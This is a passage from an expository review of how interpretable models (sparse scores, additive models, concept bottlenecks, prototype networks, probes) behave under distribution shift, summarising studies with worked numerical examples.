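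Reddy and colleagues also trained five methods on eight TableShift datasets, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table gives average target accuracy.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (guards against the worst group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM (looks for stable relations) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
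| VREX (evens out errors across settings) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features are again the worst choice for every method. But three of the five methods are slightly more accurate on the target with the arguably causal features than with all features, so removing fewer features might sometimes help. Two of these three, Group DRO and VREX, are also less accurate on the source with all features, which suggests a training problem more than a shortcut. Only the neural network gains source accuracy from the extra features (81.9% to 83.6%) while losing target accuracy. Its target accuracy drops by half a point, averaged over five randomly chosen settings of the method, so the drop could easily be noise.

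The evidence that hidden confounders caused the shifts is less convincing. The researchers estimated concept shift as the information the setting gives about the outcome once the features are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can't exceed 1 bit, but seven of their eight estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13. Something must be wrong with the estimates, though the simulation and the accuracy figures don't depend on them.

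### How deletion can hurt even when a feature is redundant

The replies concern features that carry information the others lack. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that deletion can hurt even without such information. Their simplest example has two real features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious one, s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂.

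The values of z₁ and z₂ determine y exactly, so s is redundant. But the only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this case perfectly. The training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as some common methods tend to do.

| Model | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on s | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without s | 2 | 0 | – | 2z₁ |
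| With s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2z₁ + αz₂ |
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2z₁ + 2z₂ |

Splitting the weight between z₁ and s lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. It also gives the model an implicit weight of α on z₂, about which the training data provide no information. If α is 2, the model with s is exactly right. Removing s increases the error if α is between 0 and 4 and reduces it if α is outside that range.

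For linear models with more features than training cases and no noise, Khani and Liang prove a general condition under which deleting a spurious feature raises the error. Roughly, this happens when the feature and the outcome are related in similar ways in the directions that the training data cover and in those they don't. Deletion can raise or lower the error even if the feature and the outcome are independent in both the source and the target, so checking their correlation isn't enough to predict the effect.

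The researchers then trained a small neural network on 1,000 photos of celebrities to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick. One version also received a feature that recorded whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
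| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photos | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings feature lowers overall accuracy by a percentage point but greatly raises it for people for whom earrings are misleading. The test photos come from the same collection as the training photos, so these results don't test a shift directly, but we can use them to estimate the effect of one. If all four groups were equally common and accuracy within each stayed the same, the model with the earrings feature would be right 73.3% of the time and the model without it 77.6%.

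A smaller shift would be enough for deletion to help in another of their experiments, where the network had to read the left-hand digit of a handwritten pair. The two digits matched in 90% of cases, and deleting the label of the right-hand digit reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. By the same kind of calculation, deleting it would improve accuracy if the digits matched in less than about 86% of cases.

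Removing a feature can also make a model rely more on another shortcut. A network given both hair color and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of people with the earrings shortcut but not the hair-color one. When retrained without hair color, it correctly classified 33.3% of them, because it relied more on earrings. This supports editing an additive model's curve, as with asthma, instead of retraining the model.

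In the digit experiment, the difference between the models shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also tested a method for small training sets. They used the full model to label 50,000 unlabeled cases, then trained a model without the spurious feature on both those labels and the real ones. On the lipstick task, this model reached 83.2% accuracy, nearly matching the full model, and correctly classified 58.7% of people with only earrings. A hospital with many records but few known outcomes could try the same approach.

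### Adding a feature instead

If a missing variable causes the shift, recording it may help more than removing features. In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues studied income models moved from California to Puerto Rico and found that the two places differed most for college-educated professionals. They reasoned that these jobs require communication, and that speaking English well might matter differently in a mostly Spanish-speaking place. Their dataset had no feature for English ability, so they went back to the census survey and added one.

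The first version of Liu and colleagues' paper gives the accuracy of XGBoost before and after.

| Features | California | Puerto Rico | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 points |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 points |

The new feature improved target accuracy for all 22 algorithms, including logistic regression. The gain was far larger than the difference between logistic regression and XGBoost under the same shift.

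Including the feature raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so a developer who judged features by source accuracy would have seen almost no reason to include it. The causal rule might also have excluded it. In their own income task, Nastl and Hardt classify the ability to speak English as only arguably causal, because people with more money can pay for language courses.

The same feature did not significantly improve the models when the researchers moved them from California to South Dakota. The original drop there was similar, at 9.9 points, and 65% of it came from concept shift. Presumably a different variable was missing there. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration.

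### Deleting one known artifact

Most of these experiments are a poor guide to the effect of removing a single known artifact, such as the metal token in a chest X-ray. Nastl and Hardt's causal models of hospital deaths, for example, kept 5 of 7,491 features, whereas someone who removes one shortcut keeps nearly all the features and has a specific reason to expect the removed one to fail.

In a milder test, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks. Only one task had subsets that gave significantly higher accuracy on the target than the full set. That task was to predict whether pupils at other schools would answer a question correctly, and every subset that did better left out the skill that the question tests.

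That skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, so the causal rule would have kept it. The researchers call the result an oddity. The mix of skills differs greatly between the schools, so one possible explanation is that the model had learned how pupils at the source schools did on each skill, which was of little use at schools that practiced different ones. If so, deleting the feature helped because its values shifted so much, regardless of its causal role.

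Deletion therefore makes most sense when someone expects a feature to change a great deal or reverse, and when the remaining features can't reproduce the shortcut. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model meets the first condition if doctors use the model to decide whom to admit, and Nastl and Hardt themselves name that task as one where causal reasoning may help. Deletion makes much less sense when the only objection to a feature is that it isn't a cause. It is also risky when the feature stands in for something unrecorded, or when the training set is so small that the feature helps compensate for the limited data.

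Outcomes from the target can help decide whether to remove a suspect feature. Kostin and colleagues study linear regressions that use different sets of features and are trained on plentiful source data. They prove that a careful selection method can find the best regression with n target cases if its advantage in squared error is larger than roughly 1/n, whereas ordinary cross-validation may need an advantage of about 1/√n. With 100 target cases, these thresholds are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. No method can choose reliably when the advantage is below the lower threshold. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between the regressions, so the best choice is usually easier to detect when removing features matters most.

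Sometimes a feature needs to be redefined rather than deleted. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models that used clinical concepts, which group together different measurements of the same bodily quantity, stayed surprisingly accurate.

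Whether a feature is a harmful shortcut can also depend on how the target data differ from the training data. Hospital identity misled the pneumonia X-ray networks when researchers tested them at a new institution. But in Nastl and Hardt's sepsis prediction task, removing the hospital feature significantly reduced target accuracy. The target patients differed from the training patients in how long they had been in intensive care, but presumably came from the same hospitals.

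## How sparse models come to depend on spurious proxies

The algorithm that fits a sparse model drops features, often most of them, based on how well they predict in the source data. A person removing a suspect feature can also consider whether it would still predict well at another hospital. When several sets of features perform almost equally well in the source data, the algorithm does little to favor those that will remain predictive elsewhere.

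### Models that tie on the source

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on fresh source data. Such a procedure returns one member of the Rashomon set, and which one may depend on something arbitrary, such as a random starting point.

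Readable models have this problem too. One example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this difference, but not either parameter on its own. The table shows two settings that fit the same early data equally well.

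| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 days | 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.15 | 20 days | 0.10 | 30% |

In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value used to fit D, the length of time patients stay infectious. A study measuring that time would help settle the value of D, but more case counts from the same early weeks would not.

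Their test on real data used genetic risk scores, which are linear models that add up the effects of genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that their effects are hard to separate, so developers commonly group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The researchers built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants from the same clusters. All the scores did about equally well on new British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. Among participants classed as "non-British", accuracy varied far more, and the rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. The usual rule for choosing a variant from each cluster did slightly better than random choice for the British participants but no better for the non-British participants.

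Some shortcuts are needed for the highest accuracy on the source data, so they don't come from ties. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Because the marks carried real information in the source data, a retrained network would probably rely on them too, whereas retraining an underspecified model might produce a different fault or none. More data may not help in either case. Parikh notes that ties caused by small samples fade as the sample grows, but ties caused by unrecorded variables persist however many cases of the same kind people collect.

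### What a limit on features selects

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the severity of an illness, Z, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It has two imperfect measurements:

X₁ = Z + noise with variance 1

X₂ = Z + noise with variance 0.25.

X₁ is a crude bedside examination that works the same way everywhere. X₂ records how urgently doctors order tests, which tracks severity closely at this hospital. If a model uses one measurement with noise variance v, its best weight is 1/(1 + v) and its mean squared error is v/(1 + v). The error is 0.50 with X₁ and 0.20 with X₂, so the best one-feature model uses X₂. Using both features reduces the error to 0.17.

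At the target hospital, doctors order tests on a schedule that doesn't depend on severity, so X₂ becomes pure noise. Its variance stays at 1.25.

| Model | Prediction | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 0.50 X₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₂ only | 0.80 X₂ | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Both | 0.17 X₁ + 0.67 X₂ | 0.17 | 1.28 |

On the target, both models that use X₂ do worse than predicting the average for every patient, which would have an error of 1, and the sparse model does much worse than the other. Dropping the bedside examination raises the error by only 0.03 on the source, which a developer who wanted a short score would gladly accept, but by 0.52 on the target.

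If X₂ fails only partly, keeping a share a of its link to severity and the same variance, the sparse model's error is 1.80 − 1.60a and the two-feature model's is 1.28 − 1.11a. The sparse model does worse than the bedside examination alone once X₂ has lost 19% of its link, and the two-feature model does so once X₂ has lost 30%.

Swapping the two noise levels reverses the result. The stable measurement X₁ is then the more precise one, so the one-feature model uses it, and that model's error stays at 0.20 in every setting. The two-feature model's error starts at 0.17 but rises to 0.28 if X₂ becomes pure noise (now with a variance of 2). Dropping X₂ helps once X₂ has lost more than 30% of its link to severity, much as dropping a curve helps in Lin and colleagues' Proposition 1 if enough of the curve disappears.

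Limiting the number of features a model can use favors precise features, whether they are stable or spurious. The same is true of any model restricted to a few inputs, including the sparse probes that researchers use to interpret language models. Whether sparsity improves robustness in practice depends on how often the most precise feature in a dataset is also stable.

### Proxies in health records

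*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) points out that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that machine learning can reproduce and even magnify the errors. A diagnosis enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor looks for the disease and somebody writes it down, so the record reflects people's use of care as well as their illness.

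Suppose 10% of patients have a minor stroke, regardless of how often they see a doctor. If doctors record 90% of the strokes among frequent visitors and 50% among the rest, the recorded rates are 9% and 5%. Anything that identifies frequent visitors, such as a past cancer screening, will then appear to nearly double the risk of stroke. Testing the model on new records from the same hospital won't expose the error, because those records miss strokes in the same way. The association would disappear at a hospital that scanned everyone with symptoms.

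A tight limit on features can make this kind of proxy especially attractive, because one measure of care may stand in for several illnesses. Say that a patient's risk is the sum of two unrelated conditions, each with variance 1:

risk = infection + heart failure

nurse visits = infection + heart failure + noise with variance 0.5.

The visit count predicts risk better than either condition does alone, even though it affects nothing. At the target site, nurses visit on a fixed rota, so the count becomes pure noise, though its variance is still 2.5.

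| Features | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Infection only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nurse visits only | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| Nurse visits, then the best addition | 0.33 | 2.56 |
| Infection and heart failure | 0 | 0 |

The most accurate one-feature source model uses the visit count, but the most accurate two-feature model does not. An algorithm that adds one feature at a time would still miss that two-feature model, because it selects the visit count first and never removes it. Allowing two features and checking every pair would fix the problem in this example. Real risk scores can rarely be fixed so easily, because the illnesses themselves are recorded imperfectly.

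Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found a proxy for good health in intensive-care data. One input measures how well oxygen passes from a patient's lungs into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. An explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from small trees, learned a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332.

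A smoother additive model couldn't represent the drop, but the healthy patients still bent its curve across the whole range from 300 to 600. It therefore underestimated the risk of patients whose measurements really did fall there. If another hospital measured everyone, the jagged curve would probably give the wrong risk for a few patients near 332, and the smooth curve for many more. A reader is also more likely to notice and delete a sudden drop than a gentle bend. Restricting the shape of a curve can thus spread the error from a shortcut across more patients and make the shortcut harder to notice.

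### Arbitrary choices among correlated features

A common way to fit a sparse linear model is the lasso. It chooses the weights that minimize

squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features.

When features are strongly correlated, small changes in the data can change which ones the lasso keeps. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, note that if an irrelevant feature is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to distinguish it from them at any sample size or penalty. This happens in the nurse example if all the inputs are on the same scale. The penalty shrinks the weights on infection and heart failure, which leaves part of each condition's effect unexplained. The visit count is correlated with both unexplained parts, so the lasso gives it some weight at every value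 of λ that keeps any feature, even with unlimited data.

In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider an outcome that depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less, on a feature that is recorded directly. Two other features are equally good proxies for the hidden variable. Faletto and Bien prove that as the penalty λ falls, the lasso first selects one of the proxies, and in large samples each has about a 50% chance of being selected. The lasso selects the directly recorded feature next, because the first proxy already explains most of what the other could.

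For a model that stays at one hospital, the choice hardly matters. For one that moves, it can decide everything. Give both measurements of severity a noise variance of 0.25, and let X₂ become pure noise at the target:

| Model | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, by luck X₁ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One feature, by luck X₂ | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The sparse model's average target error over the two possible choices is 1.00, so the model with both features is better on average. But using X₁ alone is still better for someone who knows that X₂ will fail.

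*Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) describes a case where the lasso's choice between correlated features is especially likely to matter. Two features may be correlated only because of how one dataset was collected. They look interchangeable in that dataset, but the correlation doesn't hold elsewhere, and the lasso may have dropped the one that carried separate information.

One remedy, stability selection, repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that the lasso picks most often. Faletto and Bien show that this can make the problem worse when proxies are equally good. The lasso picks each of two such proxies in about half of the subsamples, but it picks the weaker third feature in nearly all of them. In a simulation with ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable, many weaker features outranked all the proxies. The resulting models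 predicted less accurately than the plain lasso at most model sizes. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) adds that correlation can make selection unstable even when there are few features to choose from.

Faletto and Bien's solution is to count votes for whole clusters of correlated features and use a weighted average of each chosen cluster. They designed it to improve predictions on data like the training data, but averaging could also limit the damage from a shift. Suppose a hospital has ten measurements of severity, each with a correlation of 0.9 with true severity, and one of them turns into noise. The error of a model that uses all ten rises from 0.02 to 0.05. A model that uses a single measurement starts with an error of 0.19 and has a one-in-ten chance of relying on the measurement that fails, which would raise its error to 1.81. This protection depends on the measurements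 failing separately, and ten readings from the same laboratory machine could all fail together.

Averaging also gives up some of the simplicity that makes sparse models appealing. Nouraie and colleagues instead keep the ordinary lasso but penalize each feature according to its rank in a preliminary analysis that accounts for correlations. Their version selects features more consistently, but this doesn't guarantee robustness because it could select the same spurious proxy every time.

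### Additive models that tell different stories

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. The best four had average AUROCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so these interpretable models performed about as well on source data as boosted trees that could learn interactions, which scored 0.866. But the additive models implied contradictory patterns in the data. On the COMPAS records, one model showed no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while another that was about equally accurate showed a strong effect.

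Part of the disagreement comes from how the algorithms distribute credit among features. The standard explainable boosting machine cycles through all the features, improving each one's curve a little at a time. Chang and colleagues built a sparser version for comparison, which always updates whichever feature reduces the error most. On COMPAS, the standard version showed larger effects of race and sex than the sparse version, which showed little or no effect of either.

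A sparse model's predictions can be related to race even when its curve for race is nearly flat. Chang and colleagues warn that the model can absorb the effect into correlated features, such as zip code in other datasets. This is a problem for the argument that people can repair readable models because the shortcuts are visible, since a reviewer trying to remove the effect of race from the sparse model would find almost nothing to change on the race graph.

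The sparse version also did worse than the standard version on some small groups. The table shows the loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, for both.

| Data | Group | People | Standard | Sparse | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.5% |
| COMPAS | Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 6.5% |
| COMPAS | Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
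| Income | Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 5.3% |
| Income | American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 7.1% |
| Income | Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 19.1% |

If a feature matters only to a rare group, ignoring it barely changes the overall loss, so a sparse method may leave it out. The omission raises the loss much more if the group is common in the target data. This mechanism is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The COMPAS groups are tiny, and the result for Native Americans is in the opposite direction. In the income data, the sparse version was worse for every group, so part of its disadvantage comes from a worse overall fit.

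Not every sparse method does badly. Chang and colleagues also planted known patterns in real datasets and scored how well each method recovered them in the worst case, from 0 to 100. The sparse boosting machine averaged 22.8 and the standard one 38.1. FLAM, whose penalty also makes it rely on relatively few features, had the highest score, 53.8. How a method becomes sparse seems to matter at least as much as how sparse it is. None of these tests tried a model on a new population, so although they show how sparse models can go wrong after a shift, they don't measure how often this happens.

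### Small shifts and the Rashomon set

By contrast, Hsu and colleagues prove that near-ties persist under a very small covariate shift. Their proof shows why this is consistent with the genetic risk scores, despite the apparent contradiction.

Let t be the largest difference between source and target in the probability of any event. If a model's loss on each case is between 0 and 1, its average loss can change by at most t. If its average loss on the source is ε/2 above the best model's, that gap can grow by at most 2t, because its own loss may rise by t while another model's falls by t. The theorem's condition keeps t below ε/4, so the model's average loss on the target is at most ε above the best model's.

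With a tolerance of two percentage points, t can be at most 0.005. If a classifier can tell two hospitals' patients apart with a score of 0.94, t is at least 0.65. For a shift that large, the same argument guarantees only that a model will be within about 131 percentage points of the best, which is true of any model. Source accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that near-ties will persist under large shifts, though the theorem doesn't prove that they will break.

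The proof doesn't use the assumption that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, so it would also cover an equally small concept shift. Hsu and colleagues have a separate result for linear regression under concept shift, which guarantees that at least one model will be near-optimal both before and after the shift, provided the shift is small enough. The permitted size shrinks as features become more correlated, which is also when the lasso's choice between them is most arbitrary. For two features on the same scale with correlation r, it is proportional to √(1 − r), so raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 cuts it by a factor of ten.

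Another of their theorems shows that if K of n training records change, every model in the original Rashomon set is also in the new one, provided the tolerance is raised by 2K/n. They checked this on four datasets by removing some records and duplicating others, flipping the outcomes of about half the duplicates. All the original trees stayed within the larger tolerance, as the theorem guarantees. But changing 6% of the records raises a tolerance of 3 points to 15, and few hospitals would consider a model near-optimal if another were 15 points better.

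### Attacks, drift and switching models

Hsu and colleagues are less optimistic about any single sparse model. For rule lists, they calculate the minimum damage from an attacker who can flip one yes-or-no feature in each record. Suppose a list's first rules predict "no". By changing one answer, the attacker can make one of those rules apply to a patient whom the list would otherwise flag. If 300 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the early rules already apply to 50 of them, the attack raises the error rate by at least 25 percentage points. In experiments on three datasets, they attacked sparse decision trees one at a time, and accuracy fell by at least 60% for all but one tree. They didn't attack any black boxes, so the results don't show that sparse models are more fragile than complex ones.

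Their proposed defense is to keep many near-tied models and change to another when one fails. Hsu and colleagues stress that this requires no retraining. It works only if the replacement disagrees with the original often enough. If an attack makes the first model wrong on 90% of records, and the second gives the same answer on all but 20% of them, the second must be wrong on at least 70%. In tests on six datasets, trees whose predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree generally kept more of their accuracy. (Publishing many different models has a cost, since together they reveal more about the training data.)

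Ordinary drift differs from an attack in ways that matter for this defense. An attacker looks for the change to each record that will fool one particular model. D'Amour and colleagues give an extreme theoretical example, in which a small shift aimed at one model triples its error but hardly affects another that was equally accurate on the source data. A new testing schedule makes a feature useless to every model that relies on it, so all of them lose accuracy, however different they are otherwise. But drift isn't chosen to exploit a model's weakest point, so a tree that fails badly under attack may still perform well at another hospital.

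Switching can still help after drift if the Rashomon set includes a model that doesn't use the broken feature. When the two measurements of severity are equally precise, the set includes such a model, and switching from X₂ to X₁ cuts the target error from 1.80 to 0.20. When X₂ is more precise, the model that uses only X₁ has a source error of 0.50, compared with 0.17 for the best model, so it is too inaccurate to be in the set. Switching therefore works against shortcuts that offer no advantage on the source data, but not against those that improve source accuracy, as the ink marks do.

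Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, use disagreement between models as a warning that the data have changed. They train many models on random subsets of the features, keep those with similar accuracy, and group them by which features drive their predictions. They then combine contrasting models into an ensemble that predicts by vote. If only a few features drift, the models that don't use them can outvote the rest. A close vote suggests that the new data are unlike the old. Zuin and Veloso report that the ensemble performed best in most of the drift scenarios they tested.

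The two equally precise measurements show how such a warning could work. The average squared difference between the predictions of the two one-feature models is 0.32 at the source and 1.60 after X₂ breaks. The hospital can see this fivefold rise before it knows any outcomes, but it can't tell from the rise which measurement has failed. A hospital that had adopted the sparse score and stopped recording the other measurement couldn't see the rise.

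## Readable parts inside neural networks

Scoring systems and additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure. An image consists only of pixels, and a language model turns text into long lists of unnamed numbers. Developers who want interpretability for images or text therefore usually keep a neural network and make one part of it readable.

### Predicting concepts first

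A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. A network g takes an image x and estimates a list of named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. A second and usually much smaller model f then predicts the label from those estimates alone:

label = f(g(x)).

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models that first predict 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird, such as wing color and beak shape, and then use them to tell apart 200 species. The second step, f, is a logistic regression, so a person can read how much each attribute counts toward each species. The network g, which predicts the attributes, is still a black box, so a person can see that the model took the wings to be black, but not why.

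The researchers trained the two steps in three ways. The independent version fits f to the true attributes and g separately. The sequential version fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates. The joint version fits both at once by minimizing

label error + λ × concept error,

where a small λ lets the network sacrifice accurate concepts for accurate labels.

To test the models under a shift, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photo and pasted it onto a new background. In the training photos, each species had its own type of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test photos, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds among the species, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

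| Model | Error, ordinary photos | Error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The two columns use different training photos, so the difference between them does not measure a shift gap. Still, the standard network is the most accurate model in the first column and, by at least 13 points, the least accurate in the second. This direct comparison of partly readable models with an unreadable one favors the strong form of the claim, although the bottleneck models also misidentify nearly half of the birds.

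Koh and colleagues explain the result by how the concepts are shared. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear in front of many scenes during training, and no single scene is a good clue to them. The shortcut is still available, though. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the standard version of these bird data gives every photo of a species the same concept labels. A network could therefore memorize which of the 200 types of scene go with black wings. That is harder than looking at the wings, but some of it may have happened, because the bottleneck models' concept errors were about 7% on the changed backgrounds, compared with about 3% on ordinary photos. (Pasting the birds onto new scenes may have caused part of the rise.)

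These models did better because they were trained on concept labels, which the standard network never received. Nobody had to read the models to get this benefit. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that learned the concepts as a side task but didn't have to predict through them. It had the lowest error on ordinary photos, 16.2%, but they left it out of the test with changed backgrounds, so that test can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra labels. They also caution against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

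### When a concept carries more than its name

The estimates that pass through the bottleneck are numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry extra information. A network might give "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for grackles. A person would read both as "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2021 and 2022 that traced this problem, called leakage, and showed that f comes to rely on the extra information. It also cites a 2021 paper showing that learned concepts need not mean what their names suggest.

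Koh and colleagues' results contain a sign of the same problem. On knee X-rays, replacing two of the model's estimated concepts with a radiologist's readings usually reduced its error in grading arthritis from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But for a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the estimates with the true values made the predictions slightly worse. That model's estimates had drifted from the concepts they were named after, and f relied on them in that form.

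Leakage matters for robustness because the extra information could be about the background. The model would then use a background shortcut through the concept labelled "black wings", where a reader wouldn't look for it. In the bird test, however, the joint model, whose training restricts leakage least, did as well as the independent one, so any leakage there did little harm.

A shortcut can also be one of the named concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a test in which models classified handwritten digits as even or odd. In the training images, the digit's color indicated the answer, and in the test images the researchers reversed the colors. Every concept model failed, including a new one whose final step used the number and ignored the color, because the networks that estimated the concepts had also learned to rely on color. When the researchers supplied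 the correct number for each image, the new model reached about 90% accuracy and improved more than any of the others. This shows that its final step was sound, but the correction has little practical use here because the number already determines whether the digit is even.

### Bottlenecks on damaged images

Zhang and colleagues compared readable and unreadable classifiers more closely. All of their classifiers use the same frozen network, CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web and turns each image into 512 numbers. Three readable classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, translate these numbers into concepts before predicting. The unreadable one is a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted directly to the 512 unnamed numbers. They damaged the test images in ten ways, including blur, fog, noise and missing pixels. The table shows accuracy at the middle of five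 levels of damage.

| Model | General images, clean → damaged | Birds, clean → damaged |
|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% → 45.1% | 75.8% → 35.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% → 53.2% | 75.1% → 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% → 49.7% | 77.7% → 50.8% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% → 56.7% | 81.4% → 59.1% |

The unreadable probe is the most accurate model in every column. On general images, two of the bottleneck models lose slightly less accuracy than the probe (22.3 points against 23.0), so they are robust in the weak sense of a smaller drop but not in the strong sense of higher accuracy under shift. On birds, the probe also has the smallest drop. Damage of this kind doesn't change which species an image shows, so the test provides little evidence about shortcuts that reverse.

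The explanations changed even more than the predictions. At the highest level of damage, the highest-scoring concept changed in an average of 82% to 91% of the general images and 89% to 100% of the bird images. The models still produced a prediction and a list of concepts to explain it, so their output showed no sign of a problem.

Zhang and colleagues found a partial repair. They measured how far each concept's score moved when they damaged training images, dropped the concepts whose scores moved most, and refitted the final step. Accuracy on damaged images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points for general images and 1.8 to 9.5 points for birds, while dropping the same number of concepts at random never helped. All three models still trailed the probe. The repair didn't depend on anyone being able to read the concepts, because the method doesn't use their names.

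Concept names matter when a person has to pick out the concepts that describe the background. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests models that distinguish water birds from land birds and had come to rely on background concepts. Retraining them on bird concepts alone improved overall accuracy and raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points for the groups where it had been lowest.

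Removing the background concepts without retraining was much less successful. In one model, accuracy rose by 40 points for land birds on water but fell by 23 points for water birds on land and 53 points for water birds on water. The edited model evidently classified far more birds as land birds. Deleting the asthma graph from the pneumonia model was less likely to shift predictions toward one class in this way, because each graph in that model averages zero.

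### Editing prototypes

Another kind of partly readable network explains its predictions with examples. It stores patches of training images, called prototypes, and classifies a new image by how closely parts of that image resemble them. A user may notice that one prototype is a patch of background, but removing it has usually required retraining the network, which can take days and may not work.

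Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid most of the retraining. They fix the network and its prototypes, let only the final weights vary, and estimate the Rashomon set of the resulting models. Removing a prototype means switching to a model in the set that gives it zero weight. If the set contains no such model, the program warns the user.

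In one study, researchers added a colored square to the training photos of 100 bird species, one color per species, and asked 31 people without special training to remove every prototype that focused on a square. The participants removed about 81 prototypes each. The computing took 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 93.7 for an earlier method that retrains the network. Accuracy on validation photos fell by 0.5 points, while setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero without adjusting the other weights lowered it by 6.4 points. The study is good evidence that people can quickly remove a visible shortcut once someone has told them what to look for, but it doesn't show that removing the shortcut improves accuracy after a distribution shift.

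A skin cancer model shows the limits of the approach. The researchers judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes duplicated others or didn't focus on the lesion. They removed nine of these, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned them against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues present the warning as protection against an unreasonable edit. But removing a shortcut that greatly improves source accuracy would trigger the same warning, and the ink marks around skin lesions are probably such a shortcut.

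### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to such a list. Given activations x, it computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

and a high score means "yes", for example that the text mentions a living room. The probe is dense if it uses all the numbers. Like the probe on CLIP's 512 numbers, it is linear but unreadable, since each number usually takes part in representing many different things.

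A sparse autoencoder tries to translate the activations into readable units. It learns a large set of directions v₁, v₂, … and rewrites each list of activations as

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant,

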